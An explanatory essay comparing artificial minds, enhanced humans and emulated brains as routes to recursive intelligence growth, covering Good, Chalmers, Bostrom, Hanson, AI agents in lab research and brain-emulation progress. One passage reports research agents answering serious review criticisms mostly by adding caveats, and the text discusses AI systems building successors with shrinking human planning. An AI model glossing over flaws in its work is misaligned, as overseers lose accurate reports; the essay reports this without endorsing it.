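# Which substrate could drive recursive growth in intelligence: artificial minds, enhanced humans or emulated brains

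## What it means for intelligence to improve itself, and in what substrate

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which minds become better at producing minds, so that each gain in ability speeds the next. The best-known argument for expecting one comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design even better ones, and so on. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

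The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), filled in a step that Good left tacit. If people designed the first machine that is a better designer than they are, that machine can design something better than itself, because it can improve on the best machine people could have made. Without the condition that people designed it, being a better designer than people doesn't guarantee this ability. For example, a prodigy born to ordinary parents may be more intelligent than everyone else alive, but since nobody designed the prodigy, this doesn't prove that the prodigy could make a more intelligent person.

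Even with this step in place, the process could slow to a halt. It keeps going only if a rise in intelligence always brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption that Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, 49 generations multiply capability a hundredfold. If the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers thinks such diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he leans towards the thesis because small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example is that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of the kind. This is a single hand-picked case, and it concerns designing computers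 rather than minds.

### The loop without the machine

Nothing in the loop requires a machine. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), one participant rewrote Good's passage with "person" in place of "machine". In this version, improving people is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent person could produce better people, who could produce better people still. Another participant thought this held up as well as the original, with the same caveats. Others doubted it, objecting that a superhumanly clever person would still lack the time to master every field, as Good's definition requires. One of them added that an ultraintelligent wasp might far surpass all other wasps and still be unable to build a simple computer, let alone a greater intelligence.

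Recursive growth in intelligence needs a mind, a way of improving minds that this mind can use, and a resulting mind that is better at using it. Chalmers calls a method of making minds "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent ones. Ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible, since putting more effort into it does not produce more intelligent children, though genetic engineering might change that. Copying a brain into software is doubtful too, because past a certain point improving the copy only makes it more faithful to the original. Machine learning looks extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

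A machine shop can use its lathe to cut the parts for its next lathe. If the new lathe cuts more accurately than the old one, it can make better parts for the lathe after that. This is recursive improvement, in which the product of each round is used to carry out the next. The substrate is what the lathe is made of, which is steel. For a mind, it is the physical medium in which thinking runs, such as living neurons or computer chips.

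Generation time is the time needed to complete one cycle of improvement, here the months between one lathe and the next. The term comes from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), which shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Gain per cycle is how much accuracy each new lathe adds. A shop that builds one lathe a year and gains 10 per cent falls behind a shop that builds one a month and gains 2 per cent, because twelve gains of 2 per cent compound to almost 27 per cent. No steel lathe can cut with infinite precision, so a shop that reaches the limit of its material must switch to another or accept the accuracy it has.

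### Who improves whom

People use "self-improvement" loosely, for processes that work quite differently.

Sometimes they mean that a single mind alters itself and keeps what it gains. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* gives the standard machine example, a "seed AI", which starts as a modest system and becomes an impressive one by improving its own architecture. A chemist would be doing the same thing on a small scale if she took a drug that sharpened her memory, then used her sharper memory to find a better drug.

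Good's machine builds a successor instead, and may stay unchanged itself. Chalmers points out that a system able to create a more intelligent one might choose not to, either because its designers made it disinclined or because it concludes that a successor is not in its interests. Today's AI developers are working towards this kind of machine. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's work moved from people writing code by hand in 2021 to agents writing and editing whole files, and discusses what would follow if systems could fully build their own successors.

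A society can also improve its own intelligence without any member improving theirs. Suppose biologists learn how to raise the intelligence of children. Some of those children grow up to be better biologists, and the methods they find benefit later children. Embryo selection can only work this way, since it doesn't change the people who do the selecting. The process depends on schools, laboratories, funding bodies and parents' decisions, and each cycle includes the years it takes children to grow up. It also requires enough of the enhanced people to choose to work on raising intelligence.

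### Vinge's routes and Bostrom's paths

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described four possible sources of greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the human intellect. All but the biological route depend largely on computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates on its steady progress. He would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He grouped networks and interfaces together as "intelligence amplification" and thought this very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because it starts from a mind that already works.

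Bostrom's book describes five paths to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. It includes the paths Vinge described and adds whole brain emulation, software that reproduces the structure and workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. The verdicts below are based on the two reading-group summaries and *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a guide to the book in diagrams.

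| Path | What it involves | Bostrom's verdict in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Training or designing a mind without copying a particular brain | Can go all the way, but the path is unclear and progress may come in jumps |
| Whole brain emulation | Scanning a brain in detail and running a model of it on a computer | Can go all the way, given enough incremental progress in existing technologies |
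| Biological cognition | Raising human ability, above all through genetic selection | Likely to work, and may yield a weak form of superintelligence on its own |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Connecting brains directly to computers | Unlikely to produce superintelligence |
| Networks and organisations | Linking people and machines so that the whole thinks better | Already improving gradually, and might in time become superintelligent |

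The last row marks a change in Bostrom's view, or at least in his emphasis. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) left the substrate open, allowing for a digital computer or even cultured brain tissue, but ruled out companies and the scientific community. Bostrom wrote that these were not intellects and did much worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation.

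Bostrom argued that having several possible paths to superintelligence makes it more likely that at least one will get there. A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion replied that there are not really many paths and that they are not independent. In the participant's view, organisations and enhanced brains have limits, so only digital minds have a realistic chance of going far beyond what exists now. The two disagree less than this suggests, because Bostrom also expected most of the paths to end in machine superintelligence.

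Some of the five paths share or combine substrates. A trained AI and an emulated brain can run on the same chips but differ in where their designs came from. A brain-computer interface joins two substrates, and an organisation can consist of minds running on any substrate. Some of the differences between the paths therefore depend little on whether the material is neurons or silicon, and much more on whether anyone understands the design well enough to change it.

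### Faster, more or better

Comparing the routes requires comparing gains in intelligence, which have no agreed unit. An IQ score ranks a person against other people. It relies on the tendency of human abilities to correlate, and Chalmers warns that abilities need not correlate in an artificial system. He also notes that whether growth looks like an explosion can depend on the scale, because a quantity that grows without slowing on one scale may flatten out on a logarithmic one.

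Chalmers avoids the problem by dropping the word "intelligence". He starts instead with a capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, since better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still. He then asks whether the capacities people care about, such as doing science or keeping the peace, rise along with it. This rescues the argument, but programming ability could explode while wisdom stayed roughly where it was, and Chalmers accepts that the strength of such correlations is an open question. The worry is greater for machines than for enhanced people, in whom the usual human correlations would presumably still hold, at least near the present range.

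Gains in intelligence also differ in kind. Bostrom distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, on a later chapter of his book, compares to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones. Vinge had similarly distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running fast, from a "strong" kind that thinks thoughts people cannot. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight.

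The baker's distinctions matter because each kind of gain affects a different part of the loop. Greater speed shortens the time between generations. Chalmers relays an old calculation in which AI designers run on the chips they design and double the chips' speed every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physics rules that out, and the calculation also leaves out the time needed to fabricate the chips.

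More minds help only when the work can be divided among them. The *Superintelligence 5* notes give the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching together finish only a little sooner than one, and they also have to talk to each other. A commenter there used four lists of significant advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about as much. If so, adding scientists barely raised the total rate of advances. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and that nobody would expect a science cut back to its eighteenth-century size to keep up the present pace. The counts don't show which explanation is right, but either would weaken a self-improvement loop that relied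 on numbers alone.

Quality of thought is the hardest gain to measure, since nobody knows what it would mean to multiply it by ten. Good's argument is about this kind of gain. A better designer makes a larger improvement in each cycle and may find methods that a faster or larger group of ordinary designers would miss.

### Where the views part

Substrates differ in how quickly they can complete a round of self-improvement. A child needs some twenty years to become a researcher, while a programmer can revise software overnight. But short rounds help little if each one adds almost nothing.

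Researchers also disagree about what holds a self-improvement loop back. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or their successors would choose not to continue. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, told Wiblin (2026) that recursive self-improvement in AI probably will not cause an intelligence explosion.

Growth might not stay in the substrate where it began. Chalmers suspects that enhancement that keeps a biological core is at best a first stage, after which faster systems without a brain take over. If he is right, the starting substrate may matter less than it seems to, or it may determine only who is in charge when that shift happens.

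Writing in The Conversation, Bostrom accepted that smarter humans would build superhuman machines sooner, but still thought it better on balance to have more competent people overseeing the transition. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the safer route, but ended up unsure. He wrote that humans are shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, and that a mind built from nothing might be more benign.

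## The case for artificial minds

Good's argument required only a machine that could design machines. Later writers gave reasons to think that software could improve itself faster than anything made of neurons. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that agriculture, science and computers each helped people make further discoveries, but nobody could use those discoveries to grow a larger brain, speed up its neurons or improve the way it learns. An AI could make all of these improvements to itself, so he expects its abilities to grow much faster than human ones have. Bostrom reached a similar view by comparing neurons with computer hardware. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, examined the advantages one at a time. An emulated brain would share some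 of them, because it would also run on a computer.

### Speed, size and copies

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the peak firing rate of a neuron at about 200 times a second and the clock rate of an ordinary processor at about 2 billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links carry them at up to 300 million. Slower signals limit a brain's size as well as its speed. A nerve impulse would need a quarter of a second to cross a building 30 metres long, so a brain that large would struggle to think as one mind, whereas a computer can be that large.

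These figures compare components, and a processor may need many cycles to do what a neuron does by firing once, so nobody can work out from them how fast an artificial mind would think. But even a small speed advantage would add up. Sotala points out that a mind running 10 per cent faster than a person gains more than a month every year.

A program can also move to a bigger computer, while a human brain is limited by the size of the skull. Most of the growth in computing has come from adding processors that work side by side, but doubling the processors usually doesn't double the speed. Amdahl's law gives the speedup from *n* processors as 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*), where *f* is the share of the work that they can do at the same time. If nine tenths of a task can be divided up and the last tenth has to run in order, a thousand processors are slightly less than ten times as fast as one. Sotala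 argues that extra processors that can't make a mind faster could still let it hold more in mind at once or follow several trains of thought together. If hardware stays ahead of software for some years, the first artificial minds would also start with much more computing power than they need.

Artificial and human minds differ more sharply in how quickly and cheaply they can be multiplied. A child takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become productive, and Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for the first 18 years in the United States. Developers pay once to train an AI, and then pay only for the hardware that runs each copy. Running many copies is already ordinary practice. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), AI agents at OpenAI did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher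 each day in October 2026, up from 0.5 earlier in the year. More than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16.

Copies can share what they learn. Sotala imagines digital minds exchanging self-contained skill modules, so that only one of them needs to learn each skill, whereas a person who masters a skill has to teach it to others, who then have to practise. He also expects copies with the same goals to cooperate better than people, who tend to leave the work of a large group to others. However, identical copies may have the same blind spots, and a thousand of them could be worse at checking each other's work than ten people with different training.

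An artificial mind's ability to edit itself is the advantage that bears most directly on recursive improvement. A mind that runs as software can change how it works, either directly or in a copy. It could try thousands of modifications on thousands of copies, test each one for a long time, and delete those that got worse. No neuroscientist can do this with a living brain, which never returns to the state it was in before the experiment. Sotala suggests that a mind might even design new faculties for itself, such as a "codic cortex" that perceives the structure of a program as directly as the visual cortex perceives a shape. If it improved its faculty for designing faculties, it could use that to improve the others.

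Better algorithms can greatly improve performance. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from hardware and about 43,000 from algorithms. This is a single, unusually favorable benchmark, and programmers understood how the problem worked. Sotala accepts that nearly all the advantages beyond hardware and copying depend on how easily anyone can understand and modify the mind.

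### Editing a mind that nobody can read

Early theorists pictured an AI reading its own source code, finding an inefficient routine and rewriting it. In Sotala's example, an AI improves its ability to recognise patterns, notices inefficiencies it had missed, and uses the computing time it saves to look for more. The strictest version is Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is an improvement.

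Today's leading systems, such as large language models, are instead neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, or weights, which an automatic training process adjusts little by little. The program that runs the network is fairly short and any competent engineer can read it, but it contains almost nothing of what the model has learned. An AI that opened its own files would find an enormous table of numbers with no explanation of what they do.

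Researchers have spent years trying to interpret the tables of weights that make up a neural network. They can identify some of what happens inside, but nobody can yet read a large model the way a programmer reads code. Even a good description of what a model is doing would not be enough to show which weights to change to make it think better. A stronger AI might be able to work this out, in which case the early idea of an AI improving itself by direct editing could become plausible again.

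For now, self-improving systems mostly change what surrounds the neural network. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts these systems by the layer they alter. Some revise their own prompts after criticising a first answer. Others build a library of skills or rewrite their scaffolding, the code that connects a model to its tools and organises its work. A few change the network's weights, for instance by breeding variants of a small add-on to the network and keeping the best.

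Attempts at self-improving AI have had modest results. Systems that only criticise and revise their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback their revisions sometimes make the answers worse. Models trained on the output of earlier models can lose variety from one generation to the next. More successful systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own scaffolding code, still rely on tests that people designed. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance at some task.

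Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is a lack of self-knowledge. They borrow an idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that there was a critical level of complexity for machines that build machines. A machine below that level can make only something simpler than itself, but machines above it can make machines more complex than themselves, and the process may become explosive. The researchers propose a similar threshold for language models, which a system would cross when it could obtain and use a sufficiently complete description of itself.

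They offer this as a hypothesis, and it applies to a system improving itself entirely on its own. Evolution produced the human brain without a description of it, and AI companies improve networks that they can't read. They change the training data, the learning algorithm, the architecture or the scaffolding, train a new version, and measure whether it does better. Sotala wrote that if minds turned out to resist analysis, a systematic search through similar designs could still improve them, though more slowly. The opacity of trained networks therefore removes much of the editing advantage, but researchers can still run the same experiment repeatedly on copies.

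### What AI now does in AI research

Much of this experimental work is programming, which AI can now do well. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The rates vary widely with the kind of work, according to the breakdown from OpenAI and iXBT.

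| Kind of task | Share that agents completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs models for users | 25% |

These percentages come from real work inside OpenAI, which makes them more informative than a benchmark in some ways. But they are also less certain, because OpenAI had to estimate both how long a person would have taken and whether the agent had succeeded. The tasks also changed from month to month, because researchers chose which ones to give the agents. The doubling overstates progress if researchers learned which tasks suited the agents, and understates it if they chose more ambitious tasks as the agents improved.

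A success rate of 46 per cent means more than half the attempts failed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates how long a task can be for agents to succeed four times out of five. After allowing for instructions that were ambiguous or impossible to carry out, he gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, and about nine minutes from similar data at Google. Extrapolations from popular benchmarks give task lengths 33 and 41 times longer. Naam takes this as evidence against forecasts of imminent superintelligence.

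An AI agent's failures matter less when they are easy to detect. If a computer can check an answer in seconds, a researcher can run ten copies of the agent on a problem and keep whichever one solves it, even if the other nine fail. But if a person has to spend an afternoon finding the mistake, an agent that fails on half its tasks may save no time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes work at OpenAI that looked finished but needed substantial correction.

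The clearest success so far comes from a problem where results can be checked automatically. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and making up facts. For each behaviour, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it before seeing any result, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and received a score. It then posted the score and its code to a forum where the other agents could build on them, a crude version of the shared learning that Sotala had imagined.

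The scoring made cheating difficult. A method's overall score was zero unless it improved every one of three to five safety benchmarks. A separate check rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and agents couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model. The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden, and on all ten problems the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

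Chen and colleagues then collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

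The contest favoured the agents. The people had up to eight hours to devise an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, a selection that favours lucky ones. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence. They started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. At least on problems like these, the agents didn't need an experienced person to tell them where to begin.

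An earlier experiment at Anthropic also used an automatic score. Nine agents did a total of 800 hours of research for about $18,000 and reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means matching a model trained on correct answers.

### Judging research without a score

In both experiments, people had already turned a vague aim into a numerical measure. Much of research happens before such a measure exists, when someone has to decide which of several ideas deserves a month of effort.

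Staff at OpenAI think they still choose promising directions better than the agents do. iXBT reports that they also consider themselves better judges of code, data and scientific writing. They are not neutral, because they are rating themselves against a machine. A fair test would be hard to build, since experts can disagree about which proposals deserve support and it may take months to find out who was right.

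*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports a test in which a team led from Princeton gave agents whole research questions. The questions came from the researchers behind two unpublished papers, who wrote down what they had set out to answer. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. Some of the agents' early ideas impressed them, but the agents quickly dropped these after testing them on poor or made-up data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, never really changed course afterwards, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When automated reviews pointed out serious problems, the agents mostly added caveats.

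Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the answers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, these failures fit the Chen experiment, where an agent that pursued a bad idea found out half an hour later, when the score came back. The agents in the present case had to judge for themselves whether an idea was failing because it was wrong or because they had tested it badly.

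OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers responsible for the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas for both models. These accounts are recollections from a few people, who may find it hard to say where an idea came from.

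### Whether the models improve faster

Recursive growth should eventually make new models improve faster. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests partly on results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) gives the main figures. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate was also very uncertain.

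Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog's summary of the assessment, reports that the acceleration drops to 1.4 times when the calculation includes models from every developer. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but training compute is only one of those inputs.

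The effect looks smaller in OpenAI's own numbers. iXBT reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17 per cent higher, but the two rates come from different versions of the index and cover different, overlapping periods, so the true difference could easily be larger or smaller.

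Anthropic's staff believed that AI was helping them far more than this. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight, since people responded casually and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally fast. Amdahl's law applies to laboratories as well as computers. If agents did four fifths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only five times faster.

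### What people still do

AI systems already do some of the work of building their successors, and those successors do more of it. People still design the systems, check the results and run the infrastructure needed to build them.

People at OpenAI set research priorities, assess results and decide which systems to develop or release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By August, agents were doing more at most stages of research, but they rarely did high-level planning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a similar account of METR's findings at the company. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development could by default accelerate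 further. People also build the chips and data centres, which better code alone will not produce.

It is much less certain how long people will continue to do the planning. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it says it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely. One of its researchers told the company that he was still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but he had no confidence that this would last.

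## The case for emulated human brains

OpenAI's researchers still trust their own judgement over their agents' when deciding which ideas to pursue. That judgement already exists in human brains. If engineers could copy an able researcher's brain into software, they would get the researcher's judgement without having to invent it, along with everything else the researcher knows. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes how engineers might do this, drawing on a workshop held in Oxford in 2007.

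### Copying without understanding

A simulation only has to match a brain's outward behaviour, but an emulation also has to reproduce the internal processes that cause it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation of the diarist would recall the memory, or report that it had none.

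Sandberg and Bostrom argue that engineers could copy a brain without first understanding intelligence. They would need a list of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Similarly, a programmer who reproduces an old games console's circuits in software can run its games without knowing how they work. In 2008 this looked like an advantage over AI, because emulation had a well-defined goal and nobody could say how far AI was from success.

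The argument depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A computer program's behavior can be predicted from its logical operations alone, because the motions of individual electrons in the circuits make no difference to those operations. Small details can't be ignored in turbulent water, where tiny eddies can alter the whole flow. If brains are like computers in this respect, a model can ignore everything below a certain size. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulent water instead.

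In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought a model would have to include the firing of individual neurons, and perhaps the electrical state of their membranes or the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Two suspected that early emulations would have to include protein complexes. Only experiments can settle how much detail is needed. Sandberg and Bostrom also concede that some understanding is needed in practice, because scientists must decide which data to collect and how to test the result.

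*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* grades success in levels. One of the lower levels requires a model to produce realistic patterns of sleeping and waking activity. A higher one requires the full range of human behaviour and the ability to learn, and a still higher one requires the emulation to be able to do a person's job. An emulation would have to reach about that level before it could help to improve anything.

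### Growth from more workers

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson works out how such emulations, or "ems", might change the world. He assumes that engineers will learn to copy brains long before they understand them, so ems remain much like the people they were copied from. Most of the growth in his account comes from having more ems.

A company today can order more machines in a few months, but it takes two decades to raise and educate another engineer. Extra machines are worth less and less without more people to use them. A factory that makes the computers emulated brains run on is also making workers, so labour can grow as quickly as machinery. Hanson estimates that the economy might then double every month or so, instead of about every 15 years. He bases this partly on how quickly factories could reproduce their own equipment and partly on how much growth sped up after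 farming and industry arrived, though two cases are very few to extrapolate from.

Employers could also be extremely selective about whom they copy, and Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. As with AI, a company would pay to train an em only once, however many copies it ran. Competition between copies would push wages down towards the cost of running the hardware. Hanson expects a typical em to think roughly a thousand times faster than a person, which would fit a year of thought into nine hours.

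A research institute staffed entirely by emulated copies of the best living scientists could achieve a great deal, even if none of the copies were more intelligent than the originals. But once employers have copied the best person for each job, further copying adds workers without adding ability. Even a workforce that doubles every month grows at a constant rate. For that rate to keep rising, the emulations would have to keep shortening the time it takes to make more of themselves, or become better at their work.

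### Altering a copied brain

Chalmers noted that better copying would not make an emulation more intelligent. Emulated engineers might still design faster computers and then run on them, or design de novo AI instead. Anna Salamon called emulation "not a stable resting point" in a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*.

Emulations might also alter themselves. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* assumes that a human emulation could raise its own intelligence this way, but warns that partial progress may help AI developers first. Researchers could test changes on copies, as Sotala imagined for digital minds in general. They might strengthen some connections or add neurons to one region.

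However, engineers who copied a brain without understanding it wouldn't know what to change. AI developers have much the same problem, but they can train a new network. The equivalent for a brain would be to alter how it grows and then raise an emulated child, which would require a model of brain development as well as one of the adult brain.

Another difficulty is that small changes to a brain can have large effects. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (djbinder, 2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, makes this point most strongly. Drugs that slightly alter the brain's chemistry can change a person's mood, memory or personality, and making someone much more intelligent would presumably require a larger intervention. But ordinary genetic variation causes considerable differences in ability, and most people are sane. Some improvements must therefore be possible, although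 many of these genetic differences act while the brain is developing and might do nothing for an emulation of an adult brain.

### Recording a brain and mapping it

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work of emulating a brain into recording its activity, mapping its structure, and building a model from both.

Scientists need recordings of brain activity because a map of which neurons connect does not show how each neuron responds to its inputs. Recordings help them set those responses in a model and later check whether the model behaves like the real brain. Electrodes inserted into the brain can detect individual electrical pulses but reach a few thousand neurons at most. Scientists can also genetically engineer neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope, which captures many more neurons but is usually too slow to show each pulse.

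No one has recorded 90 per cent or more of any animal's neurons at once. Researchers have covered about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish, and about half of the 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. In mice, they have imaged about a million neurons, or roughly 1 per cent of the brain, twice a second. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that recording a whole mouse brain would require 200 measurements per neuron per second, or 14 billion per second in total, which is 7,000 times the rate in that experiment. In people, a single probe inserted during surgery has recorded about a hundred neurons at once.

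Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording of mammals to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. They propose learning from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry predict its behaviour, then applying those lessons to maps of larger brains. Schons, who led the 2025 report, considers this approach promising but speculative.

Mapping has better prospects because it can be done on dead tissue, for as long as necessary. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice to produce a connectome, and people correct the software's mistakes. The first connectome, of *C. elegans*, took 15 years and cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. The cost per neuron has since fallen to about $100 for small animals.

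At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates that the price per neuron would have to fall to one cent for the total to be about a billion dollars. Human neurons are also larger and more complicated than a fly's. The largest human sample mapped in fine detail is a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and experts have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

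Costs may fall much further. PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing system from Google Research, reportedly lets people check about 80 times as much tissue in the same time. In expansion microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells to as much as 20 times its original width, making the connections visible under ordinary light microscopes. The method can also show which proteins are present, something electron microscopes mostly can't do. The research organisation E11 Bio is developing protein labels that give each neuron its own colour code, so that neurons are easier to follow through the tissue.

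With these advances, Schons thinks that a good emulation of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish could arrive within three to eight years, for about $100 million. A convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He warns that the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that and that the costs could be ten times higher. At present equipment prices, the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion, so his central estimate relies on prices falling. The first human emulation would probably combine data from many people, so it would not be a copy of any one person. Employers in Hanson's scenario want copies of their best workers, which would take longer to develop.

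### Why most models cannot learn

Computers can already run a crude model with as many neurons as a human brain. Schons describes a 2024 simulation in which researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. It covered about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of normal speed, which would take about ten hours. The researchers had no human connectome, so they guessed the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other), while the real number is five to ten times higher.

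Work on the worm *C. elegans* suggests that a lack of data is a bigger obstacle to brain emulation than a lack of computing power. The worm has 300 neurons, and a chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple ones. Scientists have had its connectome since 1986. The best models now reproduce its crawling and some responses to its surroundings, but nobody has built a faithful emulation. In 2023, researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the connectome did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. A faithful emulation would therefore need more data than the connectome provides.

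Learning is even harder to model. A neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds, and the equations for this are fairly well established. But synapses also strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and the brain forms and removes synapses over days and weeks. These slower changes depend on proteins, genes, hormones and sleep, and scientists know much less about the rules behind them. Under one well-known rule, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. This rule fits some laboratory experiments but fails when neurons fire in rapid bursts.

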